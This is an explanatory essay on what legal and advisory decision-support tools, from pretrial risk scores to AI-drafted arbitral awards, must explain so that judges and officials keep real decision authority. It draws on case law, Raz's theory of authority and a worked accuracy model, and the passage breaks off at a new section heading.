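# Explanations that legal and advisory decision-support systems must give to preserve human authority

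## Decision-support tools in courts, law offices and advice services

A decision-support tool is software that gives information, a score, a draft or a recommendation to a human who makes the decision. Judges consult such tools when they set bail or prepare a ruling, tax officials when they work out what a late payer owes, and lawyers and advice workers when they research a client's position. The decision-maker is the person with the power and duty to decide, and the affected person is the defendant, applicant, debtor or other person who lives with the result. The software often produces a recommendation, meaning an output that favours one option in the case at hand, before the decision-maker has formed her own view. She needs an explanation with it if she is to decide the matter herself and not merely approve or refuse the recommendation, and what that explanation must contain depends first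 on the kind of software.

### Four types of tool

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, usually miss a court date or commit an offence. Two well-known American examples are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial, and COMPAS, a commercial product from Equivant. Both are simpler than their reputation as artificial intelligence suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such scores, reports that the PSA's designers appear to have estimated its weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS also arrived at something close to a weighted sum.

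Anyone can look up the PSA's nine factors and the points for each, but the company behind COMPAS does not disclose the specifics of its tool. The think tank R Street Institute (2023) could therefore list only broad categories for COMPAS, such as criminal history, substance use, family and employment. Neither tool is a strong predictor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including these two, which reported values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each value is roughly the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a person who went on to fail than to one who did not.

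To build a rule-based system, lawyers and programmers rewrite each provision of a statute as an if-then rule, and the software applies the rules to the facts entered. The Dutch tax administration builds such systems with a tool called ALEF, in a rule language that legal experts can read and a computer can run. In *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain*, Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues (2023) use the example of tax interest, which accrues on the unpaid amount if a taxpayer misses the due date. They added a module that displays the rule, a link to the law and the facts that met the rule's conditions, so that support staff can explain to a taxpayer why she owes the money.

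A rule-based system can also leave a question unanswered. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that checks whether a police force may share data under European law. If no rule fits the facts entered, the result is "undecided" and the software prompts the user for the missing information. If two rules conflict, it records the conflict for an expert.

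A checker tests a file against a list of legal requirements. Stanford researchers built one, the Default Assistant, with judges and attorneys of the Los Angeles Superior Court. Staff there review as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt-collection cases. A default judgment is a judgment against a defendant who has not responded. Staff attorneys have about four minutes for each case, and the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and 4% of them contained defects that should have prevented it altogether.

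The Default Assistant covers seven requirements, including that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) copies out the relevant passages. The program then searches the original filing for each passage and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the remaining quotes to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation with citations. A reviewer checking the date of last payment sees the sentence from the complaint and can open the page it came from before she enters her own answer. Law students have tried an initial version in a controlled study, but the court's own staff have not yet tried it.

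Language-model assistants for research and drafting accept almost any request. A start-up sells one of them, Learned Hand, to judges. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles court began a one-year pilot of it in March 2026, limited to certain civil motions, and that the company says the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that he uploads a case's filings to an AI tool and gets back a timeline that would have taken a clerk up to an hour to prepare. *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that other federal judges are trying such tools for jury instructions and for questions to ask at hearings.

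Whether such an assistant recommends anything depends on the request. A timeline is information, although a selective one can influence its reader. Rodriguez sometimes has the software draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the outcome. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, described asking a tool to analyse the law on the parties' pleadings and getting an answer on whether the law supports a claim. That answer is a recommendation on an issue that may decide the case, even if the judge thinks of it as research.

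### One case from input to decision

Enough of the PSA is public that its scores can be worked out by hand. In this invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending, has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and missed one court hearing last year. In most places, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Readiness*, staff look up facts like these in local databases. A computer then adds the points for three separate outcomes. The table applies the weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to this man's case; a dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

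| Factor | This man | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
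| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearings, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

Conversion tables turn the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk, and the third into a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. A local policy called the Release Conditions Matrix then matches the scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* requires every jurisdiction to write its own matrix before it adopts the tool. The same scores of 4 and 5 can therefore lead to lighter conditions in one county than in the next.

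The judge who receives the file is free to depart from it. California Courts' leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* tells the public that the score is only part of what a judge considers and that a judge always makes the final decision. The judge also has information that the database lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of remorse and a gang tattoo, which a judge may notice but a score cannot take into account. They add that noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, can also affect her decision.

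Suppose the man's lawyer tells the judge that the prosecutor dropped the pending charge last week and the database is out of date. Without that charge, the new-arrest total falls from 7 to 4 and the score from 5 to 3. The failure-to-appear score stays at 4, because totals of 3 and 4 both convert to 4. The judge could not work out either result from the final scores alone, but she can if the report lists the factors. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), each report must show the result on all nine factors and the three scores separately.

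### Who wants an explanation, and of what

The judge in this case needs to know which facts went into the score, whether they are correct, how the score would change if one of them were different, and what the tool left out. She needs the answers before she rules and in the few minutes she has.

The defendant wants to know why he is in custody, why he did not get the milder outcome, and what he could do about it. He cannot change his age, which contributes to the score, but he may be able to show that he missed the hearing because he was in hospital or that the record belongs to someone else. Zuurmond and colleagues sort such questions into types, including "what if", "why", "why not" and "how to", and a tool that helps with one type may not help with another. For example, a list of points explains why he received his score but not how he could get released.

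A reviewing court has only the record from which to judge whether the original decision rested on grounds the law allows and took account of the arguments made. If the judge saw a warning on her screen and nobody kept a copy, the reviewing court cannot tell whether or how the warning affected the decision. *Can AI reduce the work it creates*, an article on settlement and default review in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, proposes that a court should at least be able to see what material an AI system used in this work reviewed, which rule it applied, and why it flagged an issue or failed to.

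### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of why the tool gave its output, while a justification is an account of why the decision is right under the rules that govern it. The man above scored a 5 because he received three points for the pending charge, two for his age, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. If the judge keeps him in custody, her justification has to name the legal ground for detention and the facts that satisfy it, and the points cannot replace that. Age is in the sum because it predicted outcomes among past defendants, but whether his youth may count against him depends on the law of bail. The PSA's developers had hundreds of candidate factors, and a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) records that they chose the nine that predicted best across jurisdictions.

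In a rule-based system, the explanation of how an output was produced is nearly the same as the legal justification for the decision, because the rule the system applied is supposed to be the rule of law that supports it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues therefore return the legal sources behind a result and call them its justification. The two match only if the programmers read the statute correctly. If they forgot an exception, the system will accurately display the rule it applied, but the decision will still be wrong.

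Language models write fluent legal reasons that look like a justification, and a reader easily takes them for an explanation too. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such reasons are not necessarily faithful, meaning that they may not describe what produced the output. They therefore designed the Default Assistant around quotations that a reviewer can look up. The reviewer can check whether the complaint gives a date of last payment without knowing how the model works.

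### Appropriate reliance

Explanations are supposed to help people use a tool well, and researchers have a measure of that. Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, breaks it into two rates:

- the share of right outputs that the user accepts;
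- the share of wrong outputs that the user catches.

A low first rate is under-reliance, the rejection of right output. A low second rate is over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong output.

A single accuracy figure can hide both the wrong recommendations that people accept and the right ones they reject. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A clerk who signs everything makes 90 correct decisions. A second clerk reads the files, accepts 81 of the 90 right recommendations and catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 89 correct decisions. The first clerk is slightly more accurate overall, but contributes nothing and corrects none of the tool's errors for the people they harmed.

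Williams regards the second rate as the critical one, and it is harder to raise for errors of omission than for errors of commission. A reader can check a misquoted source because it appears on the page, but a controlling precedent that the tool missed leaves no trace there, and the reader can find it only by redoing the research.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available information, is one cause of over-reliance. Lack of time can be another, since a court attorney with four minutes to review 55 pages may accept a wrong recommendation because she has no time to test it. Worledge and colleagues therefore compare people with and without the tool. They count a case as over-reliance when assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right, which isolates the mistakes the tool introduced.

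### How widespread the tools are in 2026

The most careful figures on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Far fewer reported using AI to inform decisions (4.5%) or to make them (1.8%, or two judges).

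According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna believes the survey is the first of its kind to use a random sample. More than three quarters of the judges sampled did not reply, and the margin of error of about nine points accounts only for chance, not for whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to reply. Fifteen judges who reported using a listed tool also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". All twelve listed tools were chatbots or legal research products, so the survey does not show how many judges see risk scores.

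Figures from elsewhere are newer but rougher. In Brazil, Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) reports that AI is in use in 94% of the judiciary, compared with 59% of federal and state public bodies and 27% of municipal governments. These figures count institutions, so they do not show how many judges use AI or what they use it for. Mach's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026) reports that just over half of that year's graduates regularly use AI at work. In Britain, LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports that 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms described themselves as completely dependent on AI, though the survey came from LexisNexis, which sells such tools.

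Advice services have changed fastest. Williams cites a 2024 Illinois survey in which 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI. A year later, 74% reported using it.

Disclosure has not kept pace with judges' use of AI. In December 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reported data from Brazil's National Council of Justice showing that use by judges had risen sharply but only 5.5% of them systematically disclosed it. A defendant who does not know that a judge used a tool has no reason to ask for an explanation of its output. Sometimes the judge does not know either. Among the American judges, 24.1% had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and several could not tell Jaitley and colleagues whether their own clerks used it.

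## What it means for a human to hold the authority to decide

A person holds decision authority when she has the power to decide and uses her own judgment on the material issues, meaning those that could change the result. A signature identifies the person responsible for a decision, even if she had little part in working out what it should be. Besides the formal power to sign, she needs the practical ability to depart from advice, which takes time, information and freedom from penalties for disagreeing. The public leaflet on California's risk score says that a judge always makes the final decision, but that would be true even if the judge signed whatever the score suggested.

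### Signing, departing and judging

In Nevada, officials called referees rule on disputed claims for unemployment benefits. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan by the state's employment department to run hearing transcripts and evidence through a Google AI service, which would recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim and supply an analysis. The referee would sign the ruling if they agreed and revise it if they disagreed, and the department would then investigate any discrepancy. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

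Under this plan the referee keeps all of her formal power, but it is harder for her to disagree with the system, because she cannot read a long transcript in five minutes and only disagreement triggers an investigation. She may end up using no judgment of her own. Pasquale also relays a warning from experts that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own. The court defers because it assumes the referee weighed the evidence. If she signed without weighing it, the claimant may have to live with a mistake that no human examined.

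A person who is free to reject advice may still fail to exercise their own judgment. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a government minister had a legal duty to consider people's representations before deciding whether to protect land that Aboriginal women held sacred. Part of the women's material was marked for women only, so the minister, a man, left it unread and relied on a summary. He was free to reject the advice, but he had not considered the representations himself. In the passage Pasquale quotes, Justice Burchett held that a minister may have help in finding out what the documents contain, but "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations.

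Neither judge required him to work unaided. In a later Australian case the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every one. He would still require the minister to read the core arguments and any supporting point that might decide the case. In the earlier shoplifting example, the dropped charge is such a point because it changes the young man's new-arrest score. A judge who leaves that question to the software has not judged his case, even if she reads the rest of the file carefully.

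### When a recommendation stops being advice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how an authority's decision differs from advice. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Each has reasons for thinking he should win, such as the terms of the contract or the quality of the goods. Raz's dependence thesis holds that the arbitrator should decide on those same reasons. His pre-emption thesis holds that her ruling then replaces the reasons it rests on, so the parties should not reopen them when deciding whether to comply. Arbitration would be pointless if the loser complied only when he agreed with the ruling.

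Advice gives a person a reason to believe something and leaves her to weigh it along with everything else she knows.

Parties go to court so that a judge will weigh the reasons in their dispute. Her ruling is meant to replace their own weighing, but nothing is meant to replace hers. A recommendation stops being advice when she treats it as settling an issue and no longer considers the facts and rules behind it. It then replaces her weighing as her ruling should replace the parties', although nobody appointed the software to decide. This can happen on some issues in a case and not on others. For example, a judge might assess a witness's honesty herself but let the software's draft settle whether the claim was filed too late.

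Raz also saw that people can follow an authority and still check it for certain mistakes. He distinguished clear mistakes from great ones with the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers is a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone adds the numbers again. A reviewer who corrects a misspelt name and a wrong date in a draft ruling has caught clear mistakes, but she may have left the reasoning unchanged, so her edits are poor evidence that she judged the case.

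The main objection to Raz is that directives are weighed with other reasons instead of replacing them. Donald Regan argued in *Authority and Value* (1989) that a sensible person treats a directive as an indication of what the underlying reasons support. Strong enough reasons on the other side can outweigh even a very strong indication. Raz answered that this counts some reasons twice, because the directive already reflects them.

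The objection matters for decision-support tools, whichever of them is right about governments, because a judge may properly give a recommendation some weight. The test should therefore be whether the reasons on the other side could still have changed her decision, not whether the recommendation influenced her or even tipped the balance. If she takes a high risk score seriously but releases the man on learning that he missed his hearing because he was in hospital, she has used the score as advice. If nothing in the file could have outweighed the score for her, she has let it replace her judgment, even if she sincerely calls it one factor among many.

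Raz's point about double counting still matters in practice. Suppose a judge treats a score of 5 and a pending charge as two separate reasons to detain. The charge contributed three of the seven points that produced the score, so she has partly counted it twice. She can avoid this only if she knows what went into the score.

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one person usually has authority over a second if the second would act better, by the reasons that apply to him, by following the first's directives than by relying on his own assessment. A tool that was right more often than judges might therefore seem to deserve authority over them. Stephen Darwall objected in 2010 that an investor may do best by following an expert's tips, yet the expert has no right to the investor's obedience. Raz himself accepted that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.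 Courts have faced the related question of whether the parties are owed a decision by a particular person even when someone else might have decided just as well.

### Two awards and who decided them

In 1999 an experienced South African attorney, Peter Reynolds, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business. The parties agreed that he would have an assistant, Dario Milo, paid by the hour, but they did not settle what Milo would do. Milo took notes, did research, discussed the merits with Reynolds and wrote the first draft of the award while Reynolds was away. The sellers lost their claim, learned of Milo's part from the fee schedules, and asked the courts to set the award aside, arguing that Milo had really made the decision.

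The sellers' challenge failed. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems*, Smalberger (2002) wrote for the Supreme Court of Appeal that an arbitrator may not delegate his function unless the parties agree otherwise. The court found that Reynolds had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". He had told Milo his views on the issues and the result before Milo began to write. He disagreed with parts of the draft, disliked its structure, and spent 15 hours considering and rewriting it with the authorities and the parties' arguments in front of him. Much of this evidence came from Reynolds himself, but the fee schedule confirmed the hours, and the sellers had no facts to contradict him.

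The Quebec case began with a dispute between care providers and a public health authority. An arbitrator dismissed the providers' claim in August 2025 because they had missed deadlines in their agreement. They asked the Quebec Superior Court (2026) to annul the award, arguing among other things that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. Justice Martin Sheehan agreed with the health authority that the use of AI is not a listed ground for annulment. But a serious breach of the agreed procedure is a listed ground, and parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect him to make the decision.

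Every precedent and scholarly work the arbitrator cited as legal support for his own reasoning was fictitious. The only real references were in his summaries of the parties' positions. Sheehan concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an AI-written award before.

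The invented citations prove that the arbitrator did not check his sources. They are weaker evidence that software chose the outcome, because he could have made up his mind about the deadline and then asked the software for supporting authorities. Either way, he had not weighed the real law on the issue that decided the case. The court thought a party could reasonably believe that a closer look at the precedents would have made him reconsider.

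These two cases show that holding authority is different from being right. Reynolds made what Smalberger called a "cardinal" error by treating one condition for a payment as undisputed when the buyer still had to prove that nobody had met it. The error probably deprived the sellers of interest, yet his award stood. In Quebec, the court set aside the award even though its result could well have been defensible. The court said it could not review an arbitrator's errors of law, and it noted that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a comparable notice requirement.

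The Quebec Superior Court limited its ruling in two ways. An award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court hearing an ordinary appeal, where it can examine the merits, might also uphold a correct decision despite the breach.

### What the judges said in *FJL v TGO*

South African judges faced a similar question in July 2026. A divorced father wanted to move two children out of their private school. An acting judge ruled for the mother and then, in a second judgment, allowed her to enforce the order while the father tried to appeal. The lawyers on both sides agreed that the second judgment contained several errors in its citations and quotations. It relied in several places on *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that does not exist.

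In *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026), writing for the majority, upheld the order as correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the order but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* citation but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, and she referred the errors to the body that disciplines lawyers. She would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to conclude that AI generated the reasoning and that "the true decision maker was a machine". She then reconsidered the matter using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge.

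Milo, the assistant from 1999, is now a partner at the law firm Webber Wentzel. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), he calls Opperman's opinion the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common law world. But the opinion is one judge's statement of what she would have held on facts she did not find, and no court has yet had to apply it.

Opperman distinguished AI that helps a judge from AI that decides the case or acts as the "verifier of last instance". She accepted research, summaries, editing and drafting support, as long as the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for the judgment. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* asks at what point between a research memo and a first draft AI stops helping and starts deciding. The firm suggests that a machine has made the judgment if the required consideration took place outside a judge's mind, but points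 out that this is hard to prove. The errors in *FJL v TGO* came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations.

Opperman also quoted a far stricter rule from India's Supreme Court, which had held earlier that month that if any invented material enters the decision-making, the result is no decision at all. Lawyers can apply that rule without guessing what a judge was thinking, but it can give the wrong answer about who decided. It would void the decision of a judge who weighed every issue but missed one false citation, yet allow an accurate draft that a judge signed without reading.

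### An arbitrator who starts from the software's draft

In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator service, a human receives an accurate-looking draft by design. The service is for construction disputes that two parties argue on documents alone, and both must agree to use it. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties first check the software's summaries of their claims and evidence. A human arbitrator then reviews and edits summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on the AI's analysis of each one. Finally, she receives a proposed award, revises it as needed, and issues it.

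The American Arbitration Association (AAA) insists that only the human arbitrator decides. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the AI's draft as a "recommended award" and the arbitrator as responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies in it. An earlier version of the association's rules described the AI's role in stronger terms. The parties consented to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human would review, validate and finalise.

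The process gives the arbitrator real opportunities to depart from the software's analysis, not just a yes-or-no choice at the end. She can object to the analysis of one issue before the software builds an award on it, and she can use the draft's citations to the record to look up the evidence. But the steps the association describes do not require her to form a view of any issue before she sees the software's. If she understands her job as looking for deficiencies, she may catch what Raz calls clear mistakes without working through the reasoning herself.

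The parties see neither the analyses of the key issues nor the draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or changed nothing. The sellers in the South African case at least had a fee schedule that showed 15 hours of work.

Consent makes this service easier to defend than the Quebec award. Milo argues that parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role if they know what they are agreeing to. Here the parties agree that software will write a draft and a human will review it, so a careless review would break their agreement. A defendant in a criminal court has not agreed to such an arrangement.

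### Can drafting be separated from judging?

Courts and guidelines tend to apply one rule to these cases, which is that a decision-maker may delegate drafting but not judgment. The rule works for Reynolds, who had reached his views before his assistant wrote them down, and for Judge Rodriguez in Texas, who has software draft a ruling only after he has decided the outcome. It is much less helpful when a judge receives a complete draft, including the result, before she has thought about the case.

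A judge who receives a draft judgment from a decision-support system still makes the decision herself if she reads the parties' arguments, works through the issues, finds that the draft deals with each of them correctly, and then signs it unchanged. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view of copying in *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), where a trial judge had taken most of his reasons from the plaintiffs' submissions. The court held that the copying alone did not invalidate the judgment, and that the challengers had to show that he had not put his mind to the issues.

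If she reads only the draft and finds it persuasive, she has judged only a piece of writing. Justice Kiefel's objection to the minister's summary applies more strongly to a draft, because it both summarises and argues for a conclusion. Signing it on that basis is silent deference, because she adopts a recommendation without judging its merits while the record shows an ordinary human decision.

Reading the file after receiving a finished draft helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, writes from experience as a federal magistrate judge in Colorado that a ruling results from dozens of smaller choices, such as how to frame the issue, how to order events and which precedent to treat as closest. By the time a judge sits down to rule, "much of the deciding has already happened". Someone who receives a finished draft adopts all of those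 choices at once and may not notice that they were choices.

She would have the software ask the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, then show the judge's framing beside the parties'. It could also record the judge's first inclination and show it to the judge again later. She concedes that a badly designed prompt might harden a first instinct instead of testing it. The problem is also older than AI, since a law clerk's memo also frames the issues and selects the authorities.

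Drafting is even harder to separate from judging if writing reasons is part of deciding. The Quebec Superior Court relied on the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that judges often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Baker* (1999) that drafting reasons can itself produce a better decision. On this view, even a judge who decides first and then delegates the writing gives up a test of her decision. A language model makes the loss worse if it can write smoothly for either side, because she never meets the difficulty that would have warned her. The Quebec arbitrator did not meet that difficulty because the support for his ruling was fictitious.

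Some scholars go further and argue that a court's authority depends on its giving its own reasons. In a passage from the Quebec judgment reproduced on Barry Sookman's blog (2026), the law professor Richard Re says the issue is partly whether "the deciding court itself has adduced an acceptable justification", so it is not enough that somebody could supply one. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, argues that this limits automation. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has authored a justification specific to their case and can defend it. He says that statistical systems produce correlations and that greater accuracy would not turn these into reasons.

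De Oliveira's contrast works well against risk scores, since the points for a defendant's age are not a legal ground for detaining him, but less well against a language model's draft, which may discuss his own missed hearing and his lawyer's explanation for it. For such drafts, the limit must rest on requiring a human to write the reasons and be able to defend them. Taken literally, the requirement to write them is too strict, because it would rule out Reynolds's award and every opinion that a law clerk drafted. It is better to require that the human be able to defend the reasons. A judge who has weighed the losing side's best argument can explain why it failed without going back to the draft.

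A good counterargument is that reasons are only a record of the decision. Juries decide without giving any. Judges rule on objections and bail from the bench in a sentence or two, and nobody thinks those decisions are incomplete without written reasons. Written reasons can also mislead, since a judge may decide on a hunch and write respectable grounds afterwards. *Baker* says only that writing can improve a decision, which does not rule out other ways of thinking it through.

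Careful judgment also takes time and effort. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a reasonable way to get acceptable decisions without excessive time or expense. An overloaded referee who signs routine rulings quickly and spends her day on the difficult ones may serve claimants better than one who gives every file the same few minutes. Pasquale sees no need for a human to write reasons for a fishing licence, or for a ticket when a video shows a car running a red light. He resists extending this to contested claims, where the loser has made arguments that deserve an answer, but acknowledges that it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether anyone considered those arguments.

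The better view is that a judge can decide without writing, but writing makes it hard to avoid deciding. If software writes the draft, she needs another occasion to reason through the decision. She could form a provisional view before reading the draft, rewrite the draft as Reynolds did, or answer the losing side's strongest argument in her own words. To do any of these, she needs the disputed issues, the evidence on each, and the arguments the draft rejects, not just a polished account of why one side wins.

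## Why a recommendation without reasons leaves only rejection or deference

When a judge with a provisional view receives a recommendation without reasons, she can see whether the two agree. If they differ, she can keep her view or give it up, but the recommendation gives her nothing to weigh against her own reasons. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues from this difficulty that decision-makers often need explanations. Its example comes from hiring, but a judge given a risk score or a draft ruling can be in the same position.

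### Herbert's disagreement with the tool

Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill a senior post. He goes through the ten best applications himself and puts April, a Black woman, among the top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language, and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, so he is willing to change his mind. The company's decision-support tool then recommends a shortlist of three without her and gives no explanation.

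Herbert cannot tell whether the tool has a bug or a bias against Black women, or whether it has found a pattern he missed, such as that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. He knows that a trustworthy watchdog accredited the tool as reliable, but also that such tools can have hidden faults. If he keeps April on the list, he may be ignoring a good reason to drop her, but if he drops her, he may be discriminating. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice is arbitrary, because he cannot compare the tool's reasons with his own.

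This case is part of a longer argument about responsibility, which starts from the claim that when a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, a person should be responsible for it. A manager who can be blamed has a motive to be careful. And if April suffers discrimination, she should be able to demand that somebody admit the wrong and make amends, which the victim of a natural disaster cannot do.

That person often has to be whoever makes the individual decision, because the tool's developers and the executives who bought it are poor candidates. Many people contributed to the tool, perhaps none of them could have foreseen how it would treat April, and it may be the least biased tool anyone could have built. Baum and colleagues accept exceptions when a human has no time to step in, as in some driving emergencies, or when little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

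Putting Herbert in charge is not enough, however. Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) calls them the control condition, which requires enough freedom in performing the action, and the epistemic condition, which requires enough awareness of what one is doing. Baum and colleagues rely on the epistemic condition, holding that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it "under relevant descriptions". Suppose someone flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour. She knows that she is turning on a light, but she could not have known that she was electrocuting anyone, so she is not directly responsible for the electrocution.

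Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April. If the tool excluded her because of her race and he had no means of finding out, he could not have known that he was discriminating against her. An explanation could change this even without mentioning race. If it showed that the tool relied on an applicant's college and postcode, he could ask whether the college is historically Black and who lives in the neighbourhood.

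When Herbert agrees with the recommendation, or has conclusive reasons of his own, it doesn't change his decision. When he disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation might improve his decision, but he cannot tell whether it would without an explanation. If he had the tool's reasons, he could find the source of the disagreement. For example, if the tool had recorded less work experience than April has, he could check her CV. Or he might learn about the pattern of early departures and decide how much it should count.

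The conclusion about blame is open to doubt. A driver who knows that her brakes may be faulty is usually responsible for the crash if she drives anyway, and Herbert knows that the tool may be biased. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers tend to state the epistemic condition for responsibility in terms of awareness or true belief rather than knowledge. One reason is that a person who believes she is acting wrongly does not seem to be excused just because her belief falls short of knowledge. Herbert only suspects a wrong, but awareness of a serious risk may be enough to make him responsible for taking it.

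Decision authority does not depend on settling that dispute. To exercise that authority, Herbert must use his own judgment on the points that could change the result, including whether April is likely to leave early. If he does not know that the tool relied on that point, he cannot judge it, and he can only reject or adopt the tool's view without examining it.

### The same problem in numbers

In this invented example, a judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a creditor sued in time, correctly 80% of the time, and a tool does so 85% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong. The table shows the results for 100 cases.

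| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **Judge wrong** | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the tool disagree in 12 + 17 = 29 cases, and the tool is right in 17 of those, or 59%. So a tool that is right 85% of the time overall is only a little better than a coin toss when its advice could change the judge's answer.

Without information about the particular case, she still does best by following the tool every time, which gives 85% correct answers. Keeping her own view every time gives 80%, and tossing a coin whenever she and the tool disagree gives 82.5%. If she is right 90% of the time instead, they disagree in 22% of cases and she is right in 61% of those, so she does best by ignoring the tool every time. She can improve on these fixed policies only if she has some way to know which disagreements to treat differently.

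Suppose the tool gives reasons, and by reading them the first judge picks the right side in 80% of disagreements. She gets the 68 cases in which both were right and about 23 of the other 29, so her accuracy rises to 91%. In general, if the judge is right with probability *h*, the tool is right with probability *t*, and she picks the right side in a share *q* of their disagreements, then:

accuracy = *ht* + *q*[*h*(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *h*)]

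The term in square brackets is the share of cases in which they disagree. Reasons improve accuracy only if the total exceeds both *h* and *t*. For the first judge, the break-even point is *q* = 17/29, or 59%, which is how often the tool is right when they disagree. For the judge who is right 90% of the time, it is 61%. A judge who falls below her break-even point, perhaps because the tool's reasons sound convincing even when they are wrong, would be more accurate if she never read them. Settling disagreements also cannot correct the 3 cases in which both are wrong.

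### Relying on a track record

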